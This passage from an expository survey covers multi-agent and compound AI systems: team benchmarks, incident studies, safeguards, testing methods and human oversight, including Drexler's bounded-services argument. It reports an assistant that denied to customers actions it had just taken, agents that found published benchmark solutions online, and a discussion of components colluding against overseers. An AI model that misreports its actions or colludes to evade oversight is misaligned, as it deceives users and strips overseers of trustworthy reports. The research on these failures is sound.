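Voting also requires answers that the system can compare. MAKER counts two moves as the same only if they match exactly, but two good replies to a customer will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, though this adds another component that can make mistakes. Finally, MAKER can try a move many times before committing to it. An agent can vote on whether to issue a refund, but it can't issue several refunds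 and compare the results.

When a task meets all these conditions, an ordinary program may be able to do it without a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of the Towers of Hanoi, which they chose as a test of reliability over many steps.

### One agent against a team

Tasks that people give to agents usually involve exploring an environment and changing plans along the way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether dividing such tasks among several agents improves the results. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

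- In an independent team, agents work separately and a final component puts their outputs together without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator divides the task, checks the agents' results and combines them.
- In a decentralized team, agents discuss one another's answers until they reach a decision.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also send messages to each other.

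With up to nine models and six benchmarks, this made 260 configurations. The prompts and tools were the same throughout, and a team had the same total budget of tokens as a single agent. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change for two kinds of team:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
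| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The largest gain, 80.8%, was on Finance Agent, where the centralized team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest loss was on PlanCraft, where the independent team's success rate was 17.0%, which is 70.0% below the single agent's. The average change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

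The logs contain a likely explanation for the large difference between the two benchmarks. In Finance Agent, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third assesses the effect on a company's operations. None has to wait for the others, and the orchestrator can combine their findings at the end. A single agent has to do the same research in sequence and covers less of it.

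PlanCraft requires an agent to make objects in the game Minecraft, and each action changes what it can do next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the available materials. Because a lookup is instantaneous and every agent can see the materials, only the third agent did necessary work. The messages also used tokens that the agents needed for reasoning. Across the study, a centralized team took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent, so it had about a quarter as many tokens for each turn.

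The fixed budget makes the comparison fair, but it also contributes to the losses. A user who pays for more tokens might lose less by using a team. The independent team's poor results aren't evidence against voting, because that team never compares its agents' answers.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also estimated how much errors grow as they pass through a team. Their "trace-level error amplification" was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized teams, compared with 1 for a single agent. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the logs, so they don't mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes. The study's average success rates were 37.0% for independent teams and 46.6% for single agents, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often. The measure is puzzling for independent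 teams, since the study counts no coordination failures in them.

The results suggest that central checking catches errors. Agents in centralized teams left out necessary information in 8.3% of cases, compared with a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%, and contradicted themselves in 9.1%, compared with 12.3% to 18.7%. But more communication didn't always help, since coordination failed in 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and only 1.8% in centralized ones.

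Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted a 20-parameter statistical model to predict which team would do best. Its *R*², the share of the variation in success rates that it could predict, was 0.373 for configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler version that used only the AI model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The detailed measurements of coordination therefore improved the predictions very little, and the amplification factor by itself was not a significant predictor of success.

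The full statistical model picked the best kind of team for 87% of the configurations left out, compared with 54% for a version that used capability alone. However, these configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and predicting success rates on a new benchmark was difficult.

The best-supported result is that teams help less when a single agent already does well. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, this rule correctly predicted whether a team would help for 94% of model and benchmark combinations, although each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they describe the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle.

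PlanCraft is above the threshold and Finance Agent is below it, so the threshold and the structure of the task both explain the contrast. Workbench is an exception, because decentralized teams did 5.6% better even though single agents solved 62.9% of its tasks. Most of the models in the study date from 2025, and newer models probably exceed the threshold on more tasks. If the rule still holds, the case for dividing those tasks among agents has weakened.

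### Why teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used list of failures, with 14 kinds in three categories: faults in the specification, misalignment between agents and faults in verification. In the shop, a specification fault might be an instruction that doesn't mention damaged goods. Misalignment occurs if the shop's agent and the payment company's agent interpret "settle this refund" differently, which is one of many faults that arise where components meet. Verification fails if the checker approves a reply without looking at the delivery date.

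The ten-step calculation includes only the chance that a checker misses an error. It assumes that the checker has the right specification and that each component interprets its input correctly. A checker with the wrong returns policy will approve a wrong reply every time, so its errors are not independent of those in the rest of the system.

In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding more checkers and dividing work more finely. They ran systems of one, three, five and seven agents on 89 command-line tasks. The three-agent system had a solver, a tester that could send the work back, and a summarizer. The five-agent system added an agent that explored the environment first and another that gave final approval. The seven-agent system also separated planning from execution. Each agent passed a short summary to the agents after it.

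With GPT-5-mini, the single agent solved 29.6% of the tasks, and the systems with three, five and seven agents solved 34.1%, 34.8% and 31.5%. Sander and colleagues describe this as a peak at five agents, but the difference between three and five is less than one task out of 89. The seven-agent system often ran out of time, which accounts for much of its drop from the five-agent score, and it used more than three times as many output tokens as the single agent. With the weaker GPT-5-nano, every system solved about 10% of the tasks, so adding agents didn't make up for the model's lack of ability.

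None of the systems was consistent from one run to the next. Of the tasks that a system with GPT-5-mini solved at least once, it solved only 36% to 46% in every run. The five-agent system had the lowest figure, but it was run five times and the single agent only three, and solving a task in five out of five runs is harder than in three out of three. Even so, the testers and the approver didn't make the system as consistent as a designer would expect from the arithmetic.

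One reason may be that the testers rarely objected. In the three-agent system, the tester sent nothing back in 72% of the recorded attempts with GPT-5-mini, although the system solved only about a third of the tasks. In the five-agent system, the final approver sent work back in 19 of 257 attempts. Sander and colleagues suspect that later agents accept earlier agents' framing of the task. If the solver misunderstands a request and the tester reads the solver's summary, the tester will probably share the misunderstanding, and their errors would be correlated even if they used completely different models. Sander and colleagues recommend instructing testers to challenge the work they receive, but they didn't test whether this helps.

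### Sharing results through a common store

If every agent receives every other agent's output, the useful parts also become harder to find as the team grows. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, built a system called ScaleMAS to avoid this problem. Its agents have no assigned roles and never contact one another directly. They post short messages about completed work to a shared store, where other agents can search for messages or open a particular one. A search returns only a limited number of messages, however many the store contains.

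Messages can cite earlier ones, much as web pages link to each other. Each new citation raises the cited message's weight *s* from its old value to

*s* + *α*(1 − *s*),

where *α* is a fixed fraction. The weight gradually falls again if nobody cites the message. Search results depend on how well a message matches the query and on this weight, so work that other agents have found useful tends to appear first. With eight agents, removing the weight from the ranking lowered accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.0% to 40.8%.

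Qi and colleagues tested teams of up to 128 agents, all using the small model Qwen3.5-9B. One task was to find 20 contradictions that the researchers had inserted into software documentation. A single agent found 4.1% of them, 16 agents found 29.4% and 128 agents found 50.9%, and the share rose with every doubling of the team. Teams using two other designs, in which each agent receives the whole group's output, never found more than 7%.

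This task suits a large team especially well. Agents can search different documents at the same time, and the score doesn't penalise false reports, so a team can gain by reporting more pairs of passages. The other designs were scored the same way and still did badly, so the scoring doesn't fully explain ScaleMAS's advantage. On the only other task that Qi and colleagues tested with 128 agents, writing mathematical proofs, ScaleMAS made most of its gains by 16 agents and then levelled off just below 60%. A computer program can also reliably check every step of a proof.

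ScaleMAS doesn't directly contradict the finding that teams often do worse than a single agent, because its teams could use more tokens as they grew and a single agent scored well below 45% on both tasks. Sharing did help beyond the extra computation. With four agents, ScaleMAS solved 55.1% of BrowseComp-Plus questions, compared with 46.8% when each agent could read only its own messages and 38.0% without any store.

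The shared store also protects a team from agents that stop working. When an agent that failed at every step was added to seven working ones, the score on the contradiction task stayed at 19.4%. When each agent missed four out of five steps on average, a team of eight still solved 22.0% of the proofs, compared with 2.0% for a single agent. A rival system with a central coordinator saw its score fall by more than half when agents missed one step in five.

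In these tests, a failing agent publishes nothing. An agent that publishes a plausible but false finding is more dangerous, because other agents may cite the finding and move it up the search results. Some evidence suggests that citations favour good information. Messages that named a document with relevant evidence received about twice as many citations as messages that named other documents. But if agents built on the same model all find the same false claim convincing, their citations will be no more independent than their votes.

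## Where assembled systems fail and how they can be tested

A company's AI system gave users wrong answers for nine days after a scheduled job rebuilt the index its retriever searched. The retriever compared embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The job switched to a newer embedding model for the documents, but the system still used the old one for questions. The average similarity between a question and the documents retrieved for it fell from 0.78 to 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. But the retriever kept returning the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers based on irrelevant ones. Engineers didn't investigate until a user complained.

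*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) includes this case in a study of 150 incidents. The failure is semantic in Heckerman and Horvitz's sense. Both embedding models produce lists of numbers, so every message between the components still had the right form, but the numbers for the questions no longer had the same meaning as those in the index.

### Failures that pass every health check

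Paul and Nandy collected 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies' own reports. Each incident involved at least two interacting components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or alerted an engineer on call. They sorted the incidents by where the failure began:

| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 (25%) | an index that no longer matches the questions |
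| Generation | 31 (21%) | invented statements when the passages are irrelevant |
| Tools | 29 (19%) | a slow tool that holds up other requests |
| Orchestration | 28 (19%) | endless retries |
| Integration | 24 (16%) | mismatched data types or text encodings |

Some of these failures are easy to notice. In eight of ten incidents with timeouts, one slow tool cut the system's throughput by 60% to 80% within minutes, because the orchestrator held memory for every waiting request. In another incident, a tool returned a malformed reply and the orchestrator repeated the request all weekend, which cost $2,400.

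51% of the incidents were silent: the system passed all its health checks while its outputs were wrong. Health checks usually measure whether a component responds, how quickly it responds and how often it reports an error, so they don't detect when the retriever returns passages irrelevant to the question. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to discover a silent failure, compared with 12 minutes for a crash.

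The true share of silent failures could be higher, because the sample can't include failures that nobody noticed. It could also be lower, if engineers are more likely to write up a puzzling failure than an ordinary crash.

### Containing a fault

Paul and Nandy also tested five safeguards that limit the damage from a fault. They built a system much like the shop's, with a router, a retriever, a component that reorders the retriever's results, a language model, a tool executor and an orchestrator. They caused one fault for each of the 23 kinds of failure they had identified, such as secretly replacing the embedding model or slowing down a tool. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard.

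A *typed interface* is a program that compares every message with a declared format before passing it on. In the shop's system, it would reject an order lookup that returned "twelve days ago" where the next component requires a date. Typed interfaces prevented 92% of integration failures in the test. They would have prevented the nine-day failure only if the format had included the name of the embedding model, which engineers could add.

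A *quality gate* checks the content of an output before the next component uses it. One gate in the test blocked the retriever's results if their average similarity to the question was below 0.62, and another compared the language model's answer with the passages. Together the gates caught 73% of silent failures. The similarity gate would probably have caught the nine-day failure on the first day, since 0.41 is well below the threshold. Similarity scores depend on the embedding model, so engineers have to choose a new threshold whenever they replace that model. Paul and Nandy don't report how often the gates blocked good outputs. They also tested a *semantic validator*, which checks whether a value is plausible or an answer addresses the question. It caught 81% of the errors that had the right form but the wrong meaning.

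A *circuit breaker* stops requests to a component that keeps failing. In the test, five failures within 30 seconds opened the breaker, and for the next 30 seconds the other components immediately received a fixed substitute reply instead of waiting. Breakers reduced the average number of components a fault reached from 3.8 to 0.4. A breaker that counts only error messages would miss most failures of AI components, because these components usually report success even when the content is poor. Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that breakers also monitor quality.

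*Isolation* gives each component its own memory, network connections and request quota, so that a busy tool executor can't use up what the retriever needs. With isolation, the share of simultaneous requests affected by a fault fell from 78% to 28%, but peak memory use rose by 18%.

The figures show that each device can work but give little indication of how well it would work elsewhere. They all come from one six-part system, and Paul and Nandy chose the faults from the same list of failures that the devices address. With three or more devices, the average time to recover fell from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes, but the comparison system had only basic monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that most production teams already use automatic retries with growing delays, which would make a stronger baseline. The companies' incident reports, including the one about the nine-day failure, come from a few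 organisations and are private, so other researchers can't check them.

### Contracts between components

Typed interfaces can check the form of a message but not what one component may expect of another. Engineers can write such expectations down as a *contract*. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define a contract for an AI agent as an assumption *A* about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee *G* about its behaviour. The agent fulfils the contract if, in every possible run,

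*A* is false or *G* is true.

In their example, the assumption *A* is that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may refund, and the guarantee *G* is that the agent never refunds more than that information allows. Separating the two helps engineers find the cause of a failure. If a refund is too large because the policy service supplied the wrong limit, the assumption failed and the policy service needs repair. If the limit was right and the agent exceeded it, the agent broke its guarantee.

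Xiao and colleagues turn each contract into a small program that monitors the agent's tool calls. The program can block a forbidden action before it happens, or score a recorded run afterwards. Blocking works for a rule such as "no refund without approval", because a single action can break it. It doesn't work for a rule that every complaint must eventually get a reply, because the agent could still reply at any point until the session ends, and only then can the program record a violation. The checks don't use a language model, so the same run always gets the same verdict. However, they can cover only definite facts, such as which tool the agent called, with what amount and how many times. They can't determine whether a reply to a customer is misleading.

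Contracts also provide a test for interchangeability. A new component can safely replace an old one if it assumes no more about the other components and guarantees no less. By this test, the PI harness could not safely replace openJiuwen in Li and colleagues' comparison, because it assumed that the model would set its own time limits. Writing that assumption down could have revealed the mismatch before any test run, but engineers often discover such assumptions only when one of them fails.

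### When a learned part gets different inputs

A second difficulty is that learned components can rarely guarantee anything with certainty. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned parts, therefore calculates the probability that a contract holds. It weights each possible run of the system by its likelihood and adds up the weights of the runs that satisfy the contract. The result is valid only for those weights. Replacing one component changes what the next one receives, so the probability can change even if the next component and its contract stay the same.

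The simplest limit on how much worse a component can get, which Ben-David and others published in 2010, is

new error rate ≤ old error rate + *d*.

Here *d* is the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions of inputs paired with their correct answers. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of cases. If 10% of the old inputs and 40% of the new ones belong to some set, *d* is at least 0.3.

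Suppose the shop's answer checker misjudges 2% of the old language model's drafts. If *d* is 0.3 for the new model's drafts, the formula guarantees only that the checker's error rate on them is at most 32%. The rate could come close to 32% if 30% of the new drafts were of a kind that the old model never wrote and the checker always misjudged.

*On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) describes the limit as over-pessimistic because a component's errors may not be concentrated in the cases that have become more common. For example, suppose 10% of the old drafts and 40% of the new ones copy directly from a passage, and the drafts are otherwise alike. If all the checker's errors are in copied drafts, it misjudges 20% of them, and its overall error rate rises from 2% to 8%. If all its errors are in the other drafts, the rate falls to 1.3%.

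The shop can't calculate *d* from its records either. *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) notes that nobody can estimate this distance from a finite sample without knowing something about the distributions. For example, nearly every customer message is unique, so two samples from the same week would share almost no messages and would appear completely different in a simple comparison.

The formula is therefore most useful as a reason to repeat the test on new inputs. If the shop labels 300 of the new model's drafts by hand and the checker judges all of them correctly, the shop can be 95% confident that the checker's error rate on such drafts is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. This test gives much better assurance than the formula, and the shop doesn't need to know *d* to run it.

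Engineers met this problem long before language models became common components. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and others at Google summed it up as "changing anything changes everything". They were mainly concerned with models trained on many input signals, where changing one signal can alter how much weight the model gives to all the others. The warning still applies, but it is too strong as a description of today's systems. In Liu and Han's comparison, exchanging the harness usually changed no more results than a rerun did, so engineers need a way to find the exceptions without testing everything.

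### Twelve systems out of 729

If each of the shop's six components comes in three versions, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible systems. Testing all of them would take too long. Because most faults don't depend on all six components, a tester can instead choose a smaller set in which every version of each component appears at least once with every version of every other component. Mathematicians call such a set a *covering array*.

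Six components with three versions each form 15 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of versions, which makes 135 combinations to cover. Each system covers 15 of them, so at least nine systems are needed, but nine are not enough because some combinations would be repeated. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 12 as the smallest possible number, and a seventh component with three versions would not increase it. Twelve systems are less than 2% of the 729 possible systems.

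Adding a new version later also requires few extra tests. A fourth version of the language model has to be tested with all three versions of each of the other five components, which makes 15 pairs. Three more systems can cover these pairs, one using the first version of every other component, one using the second and one using the third.

The smallest useful example shows what this method misses. Suppose the shop has an old and a new version of three components:

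| Test | Retriever | Language model | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | old |
| 2 | old | new | new |
| 3 | new | old | new |
| 4 | new | new | old |

These four tests cover every pair of versions, but none combines all three new components, which is the system the shop probably wants to run. They can therefore miss a fault that occurs only with three specific versions. For example, the outdated returns policy reaches the customer only if the retriever, the language model and the checker all behave in a particular way.

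Studies of ordinary software suggest how common such faults are. According to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40% of the failures in a web server, and a combination of two values caused another 30%. Testing every pair of values would therefore have exposed about 70% of the failures. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. NIST, the US standards institute, reports on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that nearly all the failures in its studies from 1999 to 2004 involved one to six factors, and most involved one or two.

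No comparable count exists for AI systems, and one would be harder to make. A software fault of this kind usually appears every time the values that trigger it are combined, so one test per combination can find it. But two AI components that work badly together may lower the success rate by only a few percentage points. The shop would have to run each of the 12 systems on hundreds of tasks to detect a drop that small.

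### How many tasks a comparison needs

Liu and Han calculated how small a difference a test can detect when two systems attempt the same tasks. Such a test uses only the tasks on which the systems' results differ, and in Liu and Han's data, two runs on 45 tasks differed on about six. Even if all six favoured the same system, the result would be barely significant, because two equally good systems would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time.

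This is why 45 tasks reveal a difference of about 13 percentage points only half the time. Even the largest difference possible at that rate of disagreement would escape detection more than a third of the time. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points shows up four times in five. A rough formula for this second kind of reliability is

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(*r*/*n*),

where *n* is the number of tasks and *r* is the share on which the two runs disagree. With *r* at 14%, 445 tasks give 5.0 points, close to Liu and Han's exact figure of 5.2. Because of the square root, halving the detectable difference takes four times as many tasks, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 2,700. SWE-bench Verified has only 500.

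A shop that replaces a part to save money mostly wants to know that the new one isn't much worse. Finding no significant difference doesn't show this, because a small test finds none between almost any two systems. The shop should first choose the largest loss it would accept, perhaps 3 points, and then check that the whole range of plausible differences excludes a larger loss. Liu and Han used ranges this way to show that two harnesses were nearly equivalent.

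Detecting rare but serious errors takes even more tests. If the new system completes 445 tasks without an unauthorised refund, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%, or 70 per 10,000 conversations.

Running many attempts doesn't help if the test is faulty. In an early version of their experiment, Liu and Han let the agents use the internet. In 312 of 439 attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent found the published solution to the task online. Attempts in which the agent found the solution passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded the results and blocked the agents' internet access.

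### Whether a compliance result carries over

Most of these comparisons count completed tasks, but a bank also needs to know whether an assistant obeys the rules. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested whether a model's compliance in one harness predicts its compliance in another. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, built a simulated one with a 40-section manual that paraphrases EU rules on matters such as consumer credit, payments and money laundering. Four models that a bank could run on its own computers each handled 156 cases in five harnesses:

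- In the pipeline, ordinary code looks up all the relevant facts and the model makes one decision.
- In the tool loop, the model looks up facts and takes actions step by step, with the whole manual in its instructions.
- The search harness works like the tool loop, but the model has to search for sections of the manual.
- The memory harness adds 80 harmless entries about the customer's history to the tool loop.
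- The reviewer harness has a second copy of the model approve or block each action and message.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model neither broke a rule nor failed to do something the rules required:

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Search | Memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
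| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |

Qwen's result with one harness clearly did not carry over to another. It was the most compliant model with a reviewer and the least compliant when it had to search for the rules. A bank that tested Qwen with the reviewer and then deployed it with the search harness would have expected errors in 6.4% of cases but had them in 17.9%, a difference of 11.5 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's five results were within 2 points of each other, and Huyut detected no effect of the harness.

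Across the whole table, differences between models account for about 25% of the variation and differences between harnesses for 33%. The remaining 42% combines chance with interactions, meaning harness effects that differ between models. Huyut's test for an interaction gave *p* = 0.07, so if every harness affected all the models alike, chance would produce a pattern at least this uneven about 7% of the time. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that harness effects differ between models. The study ran each case only once in each pairing, so it has no reruns to compare.

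The harnesses differed by only 4.8 points when averaged over the four models. This agrees with an earlier study by Gringras that Huyut cites, in which the type of harness explained just 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. But a bank deploys one particular pairing of model and harness, and a small average difference doesn't rule out a large one for that pairing.

Some failures appeared in every harness. The models often miscounted the 14 days within which a customer may withdraw from a credit agreement, and handled only 67% to 71% of those cases correctly. The reviewer, a second copy of the same model, reduced rule violations overall from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the assistant refuse more legitimate requests. But it did not improve the handling of withdrawal cases, probably because it makes the same mistake about dates. Huyut recommends using ordinary code for rules that depend on arithmetic.

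The study also found that in 26% of the cases with a violation, the assistant told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. Typically, it processed a late withdrawal, and when the customer asked for an exception, it replied that the deadline had passed and it couldn't help. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

The exact share is uncertain because two language models identified the denials, although Huyut checked a sample of 100 cases without seeing their labels. The customer's second message was also scripted as if the assistant had refused, which may have prompted some of the denials. The bank, its customers and its manual were invented, some of the rules are stricter than the law, and the models ran without extended reasoning. Stronger models might count the days correctly and respond differently to a change of harness.

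### Replacing the shop's language model

If the shop now wants to replace its language model with a cheaper one, it can run the quickest tests first to find simple faults before starting the long tests.

Before replacing a model, engineers list the features of the old one that other components rely on, such as its format for tool requests, the length of its replies and whether it sets time limits. They then run the new model on a few dozen recorded conversations, using imitation tools that return fixed results. These tests expose most syntactic failures without any risk of sending a customer a mistaken refund.

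Next, engineers retest the components that receive the new model's output. Nowaczyk argues in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) that clear boundaries make upgrades safe, so that engineers can, for example, strengthen a checker without disturbing the planner. This is true of the planner's code, but the evidence on changed inputs gives less reason to expect its behaviour to stay the same. The shop should give its checker several hundred of the new model's drafts, some with deliberate errors such as an outdated returns policy. If the checker misses more errors than before, or rejects more correct drafts, engineers need to adjust its thresholds before going further.

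Comparing the complete systems is worthwhile only after that. The shop runs the old and new versions twice each on the same tasks, so that it can compare the difference between versions with the difference between reruns. With 445 tasks, this makes 1,780 attempts. They would cost about $700 at the rate of roughly 40 cents per task that Liu and Han report for Claude Opus 5.5 on difficult coding problems. Writing realistic tasks and deciding the right outcome for each will probably cost far more, but the shop can reuse them for the next replacement. The scoring should use the record of refunds and other actions instead of the assistant's own account. It should also count forbidden actions separately from unnecessary refusals, because a model that refuses everything would never break a rule.

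The engineers also need to cause faults on purpose, for example by delaying the order lookup or returning a malformed date. The old model may have handled such faults in ways nobody noticed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the pairings differed mainly in what happened after something went wrong, and a test in which every tool works would miss those differences.

After that, the new system can begin handling real messages in stages. Nowaczyk recommends starting with simulators or read-only access. The shop could let the new version draft replies and propose refunds without sending or paying anything, and compare its proposals with what the old version does. It could then give the new version a small share of customers and a low refund limit. Since silent failures took more than four days on average to discover, a first afternoon without visible problems is weak evidence that the system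 works. Daily tests using questions with known answers would shorten that delay.

The shop should keep the old model together with its prompts and thresholds until it has confirmed that the new version works. If it restored only the old model, that model would run with settings that engineers had since adjusted for its replacement. The shop should also record the version of every component with each answer, and repeat the tests whenever a component changes. In the nine-day failure, a scheduled job had replaced the embedding model without anyone deciding to replace it.

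## What overseers gain and lose

Tests run before a part is swapped can't reveal everything, so someone still has to watch the assembled system in use and step in when it goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. To intervene, people need to recognise when action is necessary and have enough control to take it. Making them responsible without giving them that control creates only an illusion of oversight. Dividing a system into components can help overseers understand and control it, provided the components are as separate as they appear.

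### What a boundary gives an overseer

Overseers can read the messages that pass between components. If the shop's assistant wrongly refuses to refund a cracked kettle, a supervisor can look up the passages the retriever found, the delivery date and the checker's reason for passing the draft. A single network that turned customers' messages directly into replies would leave only the customer's message and the reply. But a log of these steps helps only if the components can't alter it and it contains what determined the outcome. A language model acting as a checker can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its verdict.

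An overseer can restrict what each component may do. The shop might let the retriever read only the help pages and let the tool executor pay refunds of up to €50. Such a limit also has to cover whatever a component can get other components to do. For example, a €50 limit on what the language model can pay out has no effect if the model can edit order records and the accounts software automatically pays the sum in the record.

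Boundaries also let people stop or replace one part while the rest keeps working. The shop can switch off refunds and go on answering general questions. This works only if the remaining parts behave safely without the missing one and nothing it started continues elsewhere. If a faulty assistant has already put 40 refunds in a payment queue, switching it off doesn't remove them.

Narrower claims are also easier to assess. Nobody can prove that the assistant treats every customer well, but a monitor like the one Xiao and colleagues built can check that no refund exceeds the limit. Such claims are useful only if together they support the claim people care about. For example, a customer who makes ten requests of €50 for the same order could receive €500 without any component breaking its rule.

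All four advantages depend on components influencing each other only through their declared interfaces. If the language model and the checker also share an unlisted notes file, the log is incomplete and the checker's verdict is less independent than it looks. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) includes this condition in a proposed standard, which calls for replaceable, independently testable modules "with no hidden dependencies", but confirming that a system meets the requirement is much harder than writing it down.

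The number of possible hidden connections grows faster than the number of components. The shop's six components form 15 pairs, and an engineer could investigate each pair. A system of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs, and one shared file or service can connect all the agents. Engineers can't examine every pair in such a system, so they have to examine what the components share.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

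Drexler (2019) argues in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* that even extremely capable AI could consist of bounded parts. He starts from the services people want from AI, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single service needs every ability. Developing a new ability is also a series of tasks, including design, training and testing, which other AI services can perform. People could therefore obtain any ability on demand without building one agent that has them all. Drexler calls this model *comprehensive AI services*. Many earlier writers had instead imagined a superintelligent AI as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals.

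The modular approach keeps the systems that develop AI separate from the products they make. It also lets engineers test components outside the systems that will use them. For example, they could test a model that predicts what people would approve of before connecting it to any system with its own goal. If the model were already part of an agent that benefits from favourable predictions, they would find it harder to tell whether its predictions were honest.

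In a later essay on his own site, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares this arrangement to how human institutions carry out large projects. Competing models propose plans, and people choose a plan with advice from other models. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed authority and resources, while others monitor the results. He argues that an agent with an open-ended goal might have reason to gather power or resources, but a component with a limited assignment, budget and deadline does not. In his view, the whole system can therefore be trustworthy even if some of its components are not.

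Oversight would fail if the components worked together against the people in charge. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that such collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that communicate freely, and harder among many different actors with limited channels and opposing roles, such as proposer and critic. Engineers have other reasons to prefer the second arrangement, since varied proposals lead to better answers and fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies.

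### General models and wide discretion

In his 2019 report, Drexler expected AI research to use diverse, specialised tools, but a single general model can now translate a contract, write a program, plan a project and criticise the plan. In the shop, three calls to one model with different instructions could serve as router, writer and checker. Only the prompts would then separate these roles, since the same network would perform all three. Each role would have all the model's abilities, including those it doesn't need, and all three would share the same habits and blind spots. If enough copies coordinate, the result may resemble the single powerful agent that Drexler wanted to avoid.

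Drexler replies that a system can have broad knowledge and still have a narrow task. A translator has to know some law to translate a contract well, but its only task is still translation. The later essay adds that a deployed model with fixed weights doesn't change itself as it works, and that people can assign its copies to thousands of separate roles. This answers the worry about breadth well, but it doesn't show that copies of one model can check each other independently. Drexler himself considers diversity essential for such checks.

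The essay also cites the claim that compound AI systems "have become dominant" as support for the framework. Its evidence is the 2024 post by Zaharia and colleagues, which says only that such systems increasingly produce the best results. An agent in a harness is also a compound system, however much freedom it has, so the spread of compound systems is weak evidence that their tasks are bounded.

Economic pressure may be a bigger problem for Drexler's model. Waiting for a person to make each decision slows the work and adds to the wage bill. If a rival's assistant settles refunds at once, the shop has a reason to let its own do the same, then to raise the limit, and then to let it negotiate with suppliers. No single step looks like handing over control, and a firm that refuses may lose customers. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report supports part of this argument. It describes models that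 work persistently for long periods as crucial for solving complex tasks, and it lists persistence among the causes of the incident discussed below.

Drexler answers that economic and military competition creates demand for services and doesn't in itself require self-directed agents. He also argues that competition gives little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI. Human review can take little time when the important cases are easy to identify. If the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day, 4% are above its limit and each of those takes three minutes to review, one person can handle them in two hours. In software repair, however, reviewers often can't tell in advance which of several hundred small changes matters, so review takes much longer.

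Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects people to build general agents unless somebody actively prevents it, because so many want to. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he leaves underexplored. His argument is strongest as a claim that people could get most of the benefits of powerful AI without giving it wide discretion, and it gives much less reason to expect that they will choose to.

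### A checker that resembles what it checks

Goel and others tested how much diversity matters for oversight in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They needed a measure of similarity that didn't simply reward accuracy, because two very accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

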